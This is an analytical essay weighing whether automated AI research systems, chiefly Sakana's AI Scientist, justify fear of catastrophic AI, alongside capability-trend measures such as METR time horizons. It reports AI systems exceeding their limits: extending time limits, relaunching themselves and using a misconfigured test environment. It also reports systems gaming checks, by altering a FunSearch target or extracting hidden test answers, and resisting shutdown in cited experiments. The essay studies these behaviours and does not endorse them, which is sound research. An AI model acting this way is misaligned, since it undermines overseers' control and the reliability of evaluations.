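# Whether fears of dangerous AI are justified by the current capabilities of automated research systems

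## The question and the system that raised it

An automated research system is an AI program that carries out several steps of research, such as proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and writing up the results, with little human help. Most of these systems do research in machine learning, the field that builds programs that learn from data, because experiments in that field require only a computer. In August 2024 Sakana AI, a start-up in Tokyo, released The AI Scientist, built with researchers at the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia. The program wrote complete papers for under $15 each. The papers were mostly poor, and in some runs the program edited its experiment code to extend a time limit the researchers had set.

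People interpreted that edit in very different ways. Sakana AI listed it under the heading "Bloopers" in its launch post. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger* (2024), treated it as a small early example of behaviour that people worried about AI had long predicted, while some commenters on his post thought it was an ordinary bug caused by unclear instructions. The larger disagreement was about whether such incidents should raise anyone's estimate of the chance that AI ends in catastrophe.

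### How the AI Scientist worked

All of The AI Scientist's intelligence comes from a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting each next word. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, ran the system with four such models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5. The surrounding software calls the model repeatedly, with a different request at each step of the work.

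A run started from a human-written template containing working code for a small experiment that finishes within minutes, some plotting code, and the skeleton of a conference paper. The three templates covered diffusion models, which generate data by learning to remove noise; small language models; and "grokking", in which a network suddenly begins to get new examples right long after it has learned its training examples. The researchers supplied one or two sample ideas and asked the system for fifty more.

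For each idea, the language model wrote a description and an experimental plan, and scored the idea for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. It revised the proposal over several rounds and added it to an archive that it could consult when proposing the next idea. The program then searched Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, and discarded ideas that were too similar to published work. This novelty check was lenient. Each model judged its own ideas, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 passed 49 of its 51 ideas on diffusion, while GPT-4o passed all 51 of its ideas on grokking.

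The software ran its experiments through Aider, a coding assistant that lets a language model edit files. Aider planned a list of experiments and changed the template's code to run the first one. If the run crashed or exceeded its time limit, the software sent the error back to Aider, which changed the code and tried again, up to four times. After a successful run, the model received the numerical results, made notes in the style of a laboratory journal and revised its plan, for up to five rounds. It also produced figures but could not check them, because this version of the system could not view images.

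To write the paper, Aider filled in a blank template section by section from the notes. It was instructed to use only real results and citations. The program could run up to twenty rounds of searches for related work, and the model then went over the draft once more to cut repetition.

The last stage was an automated reviewer, which used GPT-4o and the guidelines of NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. It gave each paper scores and a verdict of accept or reject, at a cost of 25 to 50 cents. Lu and colleagues tested it on 500 papers submitted in 2022 to ICLR, a conference of similar standing whose decisions were public. Most of those papers had been rejected, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right 59% of the time. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that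 it rejects, so rejecting everything scores 50%, the same as tossing a coin. The automated reviewer scored 65%, compared with 66% for human reviewers, although the human figure came from an earlier NeurIPS experiment on different papers.

The automated and human reviewers reached nearly the same figure but made different mistakes. The automated reviewer accepted 31% of the papers that the conference had turned down, against 17% for the human reviewers, and it turned down 39% of the good ones, against 52%. Leniency is the more worrying error when most of the papers being graded are weak. Yet even this lenient reviewer gave the system's papers low scores. The average accepted paper at NeurIPS scores around 6. Papers by Claude Sonnet 3.5, the best of the four models, averaged between 3.4 and 4.1 depending on the topic, and in only one of the twelve combinations of model and topic did any paper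 reach 6. The claim that the system can write papers above the bar of a top conference is based on that one result. In *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated that the reviewer had accepted about one paper in eighty, and pointed out that no human referee had been involved.

A batch of about fifty ideas cost roughly $250 with Claude Sonnet 3.5 whether or not the ideas worked out, so the price per paper depended on how many did. On diffusion, 38 ideas became papers, at less than $7 each; on language modelling, only 20 did, at $12.50 each. Lu and colleagues give an overall range of $10 to $15 per paper. These figures exclude the hours a person would need to check the results, and Lu and colleagues advise against taking the papers' scientific content at face value.

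"Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising", a paper the researchers examined closely, gives a fair idea of the quality of the program's work. The program proposed splitting a diffusion model's network into two branches, one for overall shape and one for fine detail. It rated its idea 9 out of 10 for interestingness, wrote the code and got better results on some of the test shapes. The eleven-page write-up named the wrong graphics processors, because the program had no information about which ones were used, and described a rise in error from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement". The researchers also doubted the paper's explanation of why the method worked. They judged the program to be at about the level of a beginning researcher who can carry out an idea competently without fully understanding why it succeeds. The automated reviewer gave the paper 5 and rejected it.

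That was the situation in 2024. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later version got one of three submitted papers past the human reviewers of a conference workshop. By November 2026, Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That article summarised *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of internal data by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

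### Three questions that get run together

In this debate, catastrophic risk means the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, or of humanity permanently losing control of its future. Someone who asks whether automated research systems justify fear of such an outcome may be asking whether present systems are dangerous, whether they are evidence that later ones will be, or whether that evidence warrants acting now. Much of the disagreement comes from people answering one of these questions and thinking they have answered another.

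There was little room to argue that the 2024 system itself was dangerous. Mowshowitz, who took the episode more seriously than almost anyone, called it a ["harmless toy example"]. Lu and colleagues described how such a program could cause serious harm if someone gave it access to a "cloud lab", where robots carry out biology experiments, and it created a dangerous virus before anyone could intervene. But the program they had built could only run code, and only on small problems that people had prepared for it.

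The distinction still matters for much stronger systems. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of July 2026 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Both can be true because a sign of higher risk to come can appear while the present risk is low. A reader who quotes only one of these judgments will come away too reassured or too alarmed.

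To update is to change the probability one gives to a claim in response to evidence. How much a person should update their beliefs about a system's successors because of that system depends partly on what they expected beforehand. When METR published its findings on Anthropic, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that he had made only minor updates because he had already made the major ones. He was more worried than most of the people whom the report surprised. So a person may update little because they already thought the risk was large, or a lot only because they had been paying too little attention.

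It also matters whether the evidence concerns how good the system is now or how fast it is improving. The reviewer's scores for the 2024 papers measure its current level, and scores from a single month cannot establish a trend, however many there are. For evidence of a trend, Jack Clark (2024), a co-founder of Anthropic, used a different comparison in *Import AI 383*. He granted that the papers were of dubious quality, but compared the system with the language models of five years earlier, which could barely write a paragraph. The comparison is valid, but it concerns language models in general and leaves open whether the judgement needed for good research improves as fast as the prose.

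Machine learning differs from other sciences in that its product is AI. An AI program that can do useful research in the field can help build a more capable program, which can then help build the next. This process is called recursive self-improvement. An intelligence explosion would occur if the process kept accelerating until years of progress took months or less. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI may keep contributing to its own development without an intelligence explosion.

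The AI Scientist of 2024 made discoveries about toy problems, such as generating a two-dimensional outline of a dinosaur, and none of them were used to improve the models it ran on, such as GPT-4o and Claude. Its design included a modest feedback loop, in which reviews of finished papers would inform the next round of ideas, but the researchers left this out of the reported experiments so that they could generate all the ideas at the start and work in parallel. Sakana AI still wrote that it hoped to produce "self-improving AI research in a closed-loop system", and ended its announcement by inviting people to apply for jobs making "the AI that improves AI".

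The evidence needed to justify acting now depends on the action. Lu and colleagues recommended strict sandboxing, running the program's code in a closed-off environment with limited storage and internet access, and Mowshowitz called that the bare minimum. Sandboxing takes little effort, and people who consider the time-limit edit a plain bug have almost as much reason to want it as those who see the edit as a warning of worse to come. Slowing AI development across the industry, as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei urged in September 2026, would be far more disruptive. Justifying it requires either stronger evidence of danger or an argument that waiting for such evidence would do more harm than slowing down. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on existential risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, offered an argument for not waiting in 2024. He observed that computing developed with capability ahead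 of security, and that adding security afterwards has proved very hard. AI could go the same way, with unsafe habits persisting until a serious disaster. The analogy supports early precautions in general but doesn't establish how large they should be.

There are three broad views on these questions. Mowshowitz and others hold that misbehaviour in a weak system is already a warning, because a program that removes an obstacle to its task while it is harmless may do the same when it is powerful. Clark's newsletter item is an early statement of the view that the rate of improvement matters more than present quality, so poor papers are little comfort if better ones are coming soon. Others, such as the programmer Jimmy Koppel, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, think the alarm goes beyond the evidence. They argue that a coding tool that removes the cause of an error is doing what its makers built it to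 do, and that this gives little reason to expect a catastrophe.

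## The view that misbehaviour in a weak system is already a warning

Zvi Mowshowitz based his warning on a short passage near the end of Lu and colleagues' paper on The AI Scientist, which describes what the program did when its code ran with few restrictions. In one run, it added a command that made its experiment file start itself again, and the number of running processes grew until a person intervened. In another, it saved a full copy of the network after every training update, which used nearly a terabyte of storage. When experiments ran past the time limit, it sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of making them faster. It also occasionally imported unfamiliar software libraries.

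In *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger*, Mowshowitz summed this up as "More compute, more storage, more copies of itself", all for the sake of a science paper. He valued the example because it foreshadowed a real problem without doing any damage, but people's reactions bothered him. The developers had treated the incidents as funny, and he recalled a time when people said they would never let AI write code on its own and connect to the internet, no matter how harmless the model was. He alluded to an old joke in which a drowning man turns away two boats and a helicopter because he expects God to save him.

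### Why the incidents looked familiar

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources and freedom from limits. For example, a program built to prove theorems and one built to sell shoes would both benefit from more computing power, and neither could achieve its goal if someone switched it off. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, present the thesis as a claim about what instrumentally rational agents, which choose effective means to their ends, are likely to do by default. Almost any goal gives an agent some reason to acquire power, even if nobody builds in a desire for it.

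The incidents seemed to fit because the program's assignment had nothing to do with power. It had to write papers about small machine-learning experiments, and along the way it took more running time and storage and started more copies of itself. Mowshowitz quotes a researcher who posts as Davidad, who recalled an old prediction by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares predicted that agents under time pressure would learn to manage their memory better, then come to understand resources in general, and then learn power-seeking and, after that, deception. Davidad took some comfort that agents which skip the early steps are easier to catch, but added that this only reflects their lack of skill.

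As Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) note in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, however, the thesis concerns agents that are both capable and goal-directed, and philosophers disagree about how much follows even for those. Some argue that the predicted drives may appear later and dominate less than the classic presentations suggest. Another objection is that agents with different goals may also choose different intermediate steps. The time-limit edit is an instance of the thesis only if the program extended the limit because more time would help it reach its goal. Anders Sandberg raised this difficulty when the news broke. He wrote that much depended on how well the program understood what it was trying to do, and asked whether anyone had measured its situational awareness (its grasp of what it is and the circumstances it is running in). A commenter on Mowshowitz's post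 replied that the models of the time were generally bad at this.

Sandberg also thought the misbehaviour sounded very similar to that of EURISKO, a program from the late 1970s that Douglas Lenat designed to revise its own rules of thumb. He observed that self-modifying systems are hard to keep stable. The comparison makes the incidents less surprising but also less alarming. If a program misbehaved in much the same way more than forty years earlier and no disaster followed, such misbehaviour can't by itself mean that danger is close. The case for concern has to rest on changes since then in how much programs can do and how much access people give them.

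He also worried about the "security debt" that builds up when developers leave safety until later, which he said could grow unnoticed as AI programs write more of the code. This worry does not depend on why The AI Scientist edited its time limit.

### What the code shows

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist wrote the most detailed rebuttal, in a comment on the copy of *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger* posted to the discussion forum LessWrong. The rebuttal depends on the difference between the harness and the experiment file. The harness calls the language model, runs the experiments and, in the released version, enforces the time limit. The model's job was to edit the experiment file, which contains the code for training and testing a small network. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, the model had no way to change the harness.

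Sakana AI had published a screenshot of the time-limit edit, and nostalgebraist recognised a variable name in it from the experiment files. The limit therefore seems to have been one setting among many in a file that the program had been told to rewrite. Nothing in the released prompts or code comments mentioned the limit, let alone marked it as off limits. On this reading, the program broke no rule by changing it.

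This conflicts with how the story first spread. Sakana AI wrote that the program had been "modifying and launching its own execution script", which suggests that it had tampered with the software controlling it. Slashdot, a technology news site, carried an Ars Technica report that opened by saying the system had begun "modifying its own code". NISO's *Sakana's AI Scientist Creates a Stir!* (2024), a notice from an American standards body, quotes the same opening as "attempting to modify its own experiment code", so Ars Technica seems to have corrected itself. The correction also weakens the comparison with EURISKO, because The AI Scientist was not rewriting itself.

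The relaunch has a simpler explanation. In the prompt, the developers told the model that after each change "we will run the command", gave the command, and insisted in capital letters that the proposed change must use this format. They meant that other software would run the file and that the edit had to be compatible with the command. According to nostalgebraist, the model probably took this to mean that its change should run the command. Nostalgebraist considered the checkpoints a waste. The thesis of instrumental convergence concerns resources that help an agent reach its goal, and a terabyte of copies did not help the experiment.

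Jimmy Koppel, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, attributed the time-limit edit to the software sending time-outs back to Aider as errors to be fixed. Removing the limit is an obvious way to fix a time-out.

Lu and colleagues also liked one result of the same procedure. They had forgotten to create a results folder for the grokking experiments, and in every run that went on to produce a paper, the model fixed the resulting error. They listed this among the "unexpected positive results" of having few guardrails. The missing folder and the time limit were both obstacles to finishing a run, and apparently nothing in the prompts indicated that people wanted the model to fix the first but leave the second alone.

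The rebuttal has gaps, most of which nostalgebraist pointed out. The screenshots match nothing in the released experiment logs and appear to come from an earlier version of the code, which might have contained a note protecting the limit. The developers have since given a fuller account in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising behaviour in AI systems. They say the program had a two-hour budget and changed the limit to four hours. The budget matches the 7,200-second limit listed in Lu and colleagues' later paper. But the new account repeats the phrase about the program's "own execution script" and places the work in a "controlled sandbox", whereas the 2024 paper described "minimal direct sandboxing". It mentions no instruction to leave the limit alone. The published evidence favours nostalgebraist on the most important point, whether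 the program overrode something it had been told to respect.

### Whether the reason matters

Another commenter on Mowshowitz's post compared the program to a junior engineer who makes a failing test pass by raising its timeout. Such an engineer has usually misunderstood the goal, which is to show that the code is correct, and isn't trying to deceive anyone. The commenter thought The AI Scientist had made the same kind of mistake, but still found the behaviour concerning. A mistake like this can lead a program to remove a barrier even when no deception is involved.

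This reply preserves the practical half of Mowshowitz's argument, since a system can do harm without a motive. Dharna and colleagues describe a program that researchers trained to control the plasma in an experimental fusion reactor. It succeeded by using magnetic coils intended for another purpose. The physicists were impressed, but asked the team never to do it again because the strain might break the machine. The program had no information about mechanical strain. A research agent that misunderstands a limit on laboratory equipment could do similar damage, and the remedy is to put important limits where the agent can't change them.

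*Closing the empirical loop* describes a later research system built this way.

The coding agent in *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) sets its own timeout up to a fixed maximum, and separate limits apply to storage. Extending the timeout within that maximum is an ordinary decision about the experiment. If The AI Scientist had worked this way, extending its timeout from two hours to four would not have caused alarm.

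Replying this way means giving up the claim that the program wanted resources, and with it much of the reason to expect worse from its successors. If a confusing prompt caused the incident, better models and clearer instructions should make such incidents rarer, but if the program took more time because it recognised time as useful, better models might do so more skilfully. Mowshowitz's use of "foreshadow" depends on something closer to the second explanation, and the commenter who defended his concern did not think the incident was a conclusive example of instrumental convergence.

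A middle position is that a system can learn to get around limits without understanding them, provided that its training or search rewards the result. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, looks for mathematical results by having a language model write programs, scoring them automatically and building on the best. One of its developers told Dharna and colleagues that FunSearch had found where the computer's memory held the correct answer and changed it to make the target easier to hit. A stronger search will find more such tricks, so misbehaviour without understanding may persist as systems improve. But the incidents of 2024 are weak evidence for this, because The AI Scientist prompted existing models without training them on the outcome of its runs.

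There is still little evidence on how a model's bad tendencies change during training. Alparslan and colleagues tested successive versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model, on 76 tasks. Another language model judged whether each answer contained reasoning such as how to evade shutdown or hide unwanted behaviour. The share of such answers rose from 25.0% after an early stage of fine-tuning to 46.1% early in reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for correct answers in fields like mathematics and coding. It then fell to 11.8% by the end. The peak is uncertain because a second judge agreed with only 55% of the verdicts at that stage. The tasks also measured what the model wrote, which may differ from what it would do. Still, the result counts against assuming that a bad tendency in an unfinished system will grow with further training.

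### The o1 test

A month after The AI Scientist, OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model, and reported an incident from its safety tests that fits Mowshowitz's account better. The testers had set o1 a hacking exercise, but a setup mistake made the target unreachable. The model found another part of the test environment that the testers had misconfigured and used it to reach the target. OpenAI called the behaviour benign and within the range of troubleshooting it expected, but also wrote, as quoted by Astral Codex Ten, that it reflected "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking".

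Here the model gained access that the testers had not meant to give it and used that access for its task, which goes further than changing a setting in a file it had orders to edit. The extra access clearly served the goal, so the complaint about waste does not apply. But the testers had asked for hacking and, as Scott Alexander pointed out, had not told the model to leave their own systems alone. The incident is good evidence that a model can find and use unexpected resources when its assigned route fails, but little evidence of whether the model would have done so against a clear prohibition.

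### Telling confusion from the pursuit of resources

The most direct test is to state the rule plainly and see whether the behaviour stops. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* did this for an experiment by Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, in which models had interfered with attempts to shut them down. The DeepMind researchers read the reasoning of one such model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and concluded that it was misguidedly trying to finish what it took to be its main task. When they told it that allowing shutdown came first, it stopped resisting. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports over 100,000 trials on thirteen models, whose behaviour also varied with the strength and clarity of the instruction to allow shutdown.

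A model that obeys once the rule is clear may still have reasoned that shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task. That would be instrumental reasoning in a narrow sense, tied to one task and too weak to override an explicit order. An experiment can detect it only by varying whether the forbidden act helps the model finish the task.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues built seven workplace tasks for this purpose. In the one most like the 2024 incident, an agent has to preserve a machine-learning training run that cost controls are about to end. It can save its progress and ask for an extension, or tamper with the controls. Each task came in eight versions, which varied, for example, whether the rules forbade the shortcut, whether it would help, and whether the permitted route worked. Ten models attempted every version three times, for 1,680 runs in total.

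The models took shortcuts in 86 runs, or 5.1%. When the rules forbade the shortcut, they took it in 4 of 210 runs if the permitted route worked and in 37 of 210 if that route was blocked. When the rules allowed the shortcut, making it useless lowered the rate by 7.6 percentage points, almost to zero. The models were therefore responding to how useful the shortcut was. Telling them that success was critical made no difference.

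Misunderstanding is also a poorer explanation here than it was in 2024. In 69 of the 83 cases where transcripts confirmed that the agent took a shortcut for the sake of the task, it had opened the relevant policy or a document stating the limit, and in 74 it had tried the official route first. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues acknowledge that opening a document doesn't prove that a model understood it, and they found no sign of coherent planning against users. Two Gemini models produced 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 produced none. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, a reminder of the policy cut shortcuts on blocked tasks from 13 of 18 runs to 4 of 18. So some current agents do break rules because it helps them complete the task, but they seldom do it.

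Nobody appears to have run a comparable test on The AI Scientist, although it would be inexpensive. Researchers could run the same experiments with and without a plain statement that the model must not change the time limit, and add a version in which a second, fixed limit made extending the first one useless. They would need to keep the full prompts and logs, which the 2024 screenshots did not include. If the edits stopped once the rule was clear, confusion would be the better explanation. If they continued, and mainly when more time would help, the program would be overriding a limit it had been told not to change in order to complete its task. Even that would not show instrumental convergence in the sense that worried Mowshowitz. The same system would also have to seek time, storage or access across many unrelated goals, and preferably take more than the task required.

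## The view that the rate of improvement matters more than present quality

Someone who thinks the time-limit edit was an ordinary bug can still find The AI Scientist worrying. Jack Clark's comparison with the language models of five years earlier did not depend on misbehaviour, and another five years of progress might bring a similar gain.

When *Nature* published the paper on the system in March 2026, its developer, Sakana AI, wrote that once a new capability in machine learning starts to work, "it becomes superhuman surprisingly soon". Lu and colleagues were more cautious in the paper itself. They wrote that such systems can surpass people within a few years, given more computing power, better models and better techniques, but that some weaknesses have persisted. AI systems are still easy to fool and still make false statements with confidence.

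The full argument has four premises:

1. The research ability of AI systems is improving at a rate that people can measure.
2. That rate will hold for long enough to matter.
3. The ability that would make these systems dangerous is improving along with the abilities that the tests measure.
4. Preparing for dangerous systems takes longer than the time left before they arrive.

People who accept all four claims conclude that anyone who waits for AI to write good papers will start preparing too late. Benchmark scores can show that AI is improving, but the rest of the argument needs other support.

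### Better papers from newer models

Lu and colleagues ran The AI Scientist with a series of models, from GPT-4 to Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5, and had their automated reviewer grade the resulting papers. Scores rose with the model's release date, which accounted for about half of the variation (R² = 0.517). On average, papers from the most recent models came close to the borderline for acceptance at a conference workshop. That is a modest standard, since the workshop the researchers submitted papers to accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. Papers also improved when the system could run more experiments for each one.

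Sakana AI calls this "a clear scaling law". The term usually refers to a formula that predicts a model's performance from the computing power and data used to train it. Lu and colleagues found a looser relationship, a correlation between paper quality and date over about two years. Their graph also combines papers from the original, template-based system with papers from a later version that writes its own starting code, so better software may explain part of the rise.

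The automated reviewer is a bigger problem. It accepted 52% of the 2025 papers that the conference had rejected, which it could not have seen in training. Leniency alone would not create a trend, since it would raise the scores of papers by older and newer models alike. But newer models may write more polished prose, which a reviewer that is itself a language model could reward. Only three papers went to human reviewers, too few to check the trend. The finding makes it likely that the papers are getting better, but it is weaker evidence that the research in them is improving.

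### How the two main trend measures work

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do self-contained tasks as quickly as they can. For most tasks, the typical time of those who succeed (the geometric mean) becomes the task's length. An AI model then attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times, and METR fits a curve that gives the chance of success at each length. It can be written as:

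p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours, and the model usually finishes them several times faster. The people METR hires are as new to each task as a new employee would be, so someone who knew the project well would need less time. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

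Timothy B. Lee (2026) lists the main measurements in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, managed tasks of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at about 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite.

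The other main measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research institute Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. No single benchmark stays useful for long, because early models fail nearly all of a hard test and later ones pass nearly all of an easy one. Epoch AI therefore estimates model ability and test difficulty together, relying on the many models that have taken several of the same tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the calculation for a mathematics index on the same scale. A model's chance of answering a question correctly depends on its ability minus the question's difficulty, multiplied by a number that measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones.

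Epoch AI scores models on an arbitrary scale, set by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 162. The overall scores hide differences between fields. Astra leads on mathematics with 170, but on software engineering it scores 164, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

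The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon show similar rates of improvement. Epoch AI puts progress on the ECI since late 2024 at 14 points a year, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian article on OpenAI's research agents. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success, so 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every 4.3 months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's own chart. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks because both measures draw heavily on programming and mathematics.

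### Whether progress has sped up

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether AI was improving faster than before, using four measures: the ECI, METR's 50% time horizon, Epoch's own mathematics index, and an index from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, it fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months. It then added another data point and repeated the process. Testing the curves on data they had not been fitted to makes it harder for a flexible curve to score well by fitting noise.

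Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering. For the time horizon, Epoch AI used the logarithm, so a straight line means a constant doubling time. Performance jumped once when reasoning models appeared, then improved two to three times as fast as before. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. This may be because it allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the conditions developers have trained for, or because its data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared.

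A pair of straight lines describes progress that sped up once and then kept its new rate, without the continuing acceleration of an intelligence explosion. Several curves that bend upward throughout also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks progress is still speeding up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he grants that public models alone could support the case for a single step at Mythos and no other change, but he thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out.

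### From sixteen hours to a month

A working month is about 167 hours, or 10.4 times the 16-hour time horizon estimated for Mythos Preview, so the horizon would have to double about 3.4 times to reach a month. How soon that happens depends on the doubling time. METR estimated seven months in its original study and 89 days for models released since 2024 in its January 2026 update (METR, 2026).

| Doubling time | Months needed | Date, counting from May 2026 |
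|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 | March 2027 |
| 4 months | 14 | July 2027 |
| 7 months | 24 | May 2028 |

The starting point is as uncertain as the pace. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite and left METR with little to set an upper limit. At a four-month doubling time, a model would take about 20 months to reach a month-long horizon from 5 hours, but only about 5 months from 66 hours. METR's David Rein, quoted by Timothy B. Lee, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could have been a statistical artefact.

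In the January update, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks, and the rest relied on estimates. Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such runs.

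It is also unclear what a month-long horizon would mean in practice. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) observed that all its longer tasks are self-contained, while most human projects lasting months require collaboration. None of the tasks involve going back and forth with a manager. The table therefore gives dates for reaching a score on this kind of test, which could be well before or after an AI system can take over a month of someone's job.

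### Whether the trend will hold

Every exponential trend ends eventually, and steady growth so far is poor evidence of where it will stop. METR found that an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and it has seen no evidence of a slowdown. But the early part of an S-shaped curve also looks exponential. METR points out that when such a curve is fitted to the early part alone, small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings.

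The trend argument requires only a few more doublings, though. Going from GPT-3.5's 30 seconds to 16 hours took about eleven doublings, and reaching a month-long horizon would take 3.4 more. Anyone who expects the trend to break before then should be able to give a reason. One possible reason is that the faster pace came from training models to reason, and developers may already have made the easiest gains. If the doubling time went back to seven months, the date in the table would move from 2027 to 2028, giving people only a little more time to prepare. A complete stall would weaken the argument far more, and none of these measurements can rule one out.

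Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, were more optimistic about how much progress was left. They noted that the improvements of 2025 had come largely without bigger training runs. This suggested to them that developers still had clever techniques to find, and that capabilities were more likely to keep improving than to level off.

The curve could also bend upward. METR accepts in its January note that an AI able to do everything people can do would have an infinite time horizon, so growth would eventually have to become faster than exponential. There is little data on how sharply that would happen, and forecasts are very sensitive to it. Mowshowitz writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a small change in how fast any exponential accelerates can move a date dramatically.

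### Whether the tests measure the right ability

METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that software can score. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that this makes them so unlike real work that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers or threaten anyone. Mistakes in the tasks rarely carry a penalty, resources are rarely limited, and no other people are involved. He also objects that the human completion times come from a small, biased sample of METR's peers.

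METR accepts much of this. Its researchers found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that performance fell substantially when they judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scores. They reply that they found similar exponential trends in other fields, although the horizons differed greatly. If a model's horizon on messy work is always a tenth of its horizon on clean tasks, messy work reaches any given horizon 3.3 doublings later, or about 13 months if the horizon doubles every four months. Similarly, if the problem Witkin sees in the human sample distorts all the human times by the same factor, every horizon changes by the same factor and the doubling time doesn't change. His objection is stronger if the error grows with the length of the task, which is hard to rule out because so many of the long tasks rely on estimates.

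Naam argues that the gap is growing. From figures that OpenAI and Google published on their staff's use of AI, he calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Converting ECI scores into time horizons gives a figure 33 times higher than OpenAI's. If the gap stayed constant, it would delay the trend by about five doublings. But Naam finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts. If that continues, adding a fixed delay to METR's curve will not give the right dates for real research.

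Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, complains that a graph requiring only 50% success does not address reliable performance. Requiring higher reliability shortens the horizon considerably. Naam puts Mythos Preview's horizon at 4 hours for 80% success, a quarter of its 16-hour horizon for 50%. That corresponds to β = 1 in the formula for METR's curve, and if the same curve held at higher success rates, the model would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 10 minutes or less. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more very short tasks.

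The usual reply is that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so high reliability should follow the same trend with a delay. If β, the steepness of METR's success curve, stays at 1, going from 50% to 99% success on tasks of a given length takes 6.6 doublings, or a little over two years at one doubling every four months. Figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) cast some doubt on whether β stays fixed. Between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to each month's pair of figures gives a β of about 1 in March and about two-thirds in October. With the flatter curve, an agent reaches 80% success only on tasks an eighth as long as its 50% horizon, instead of a quarter. Agents were getting better at long tasks faster than they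 were becoming reliable on short ones. However, the fit is rough because it uses only two figures for each month, and OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents.

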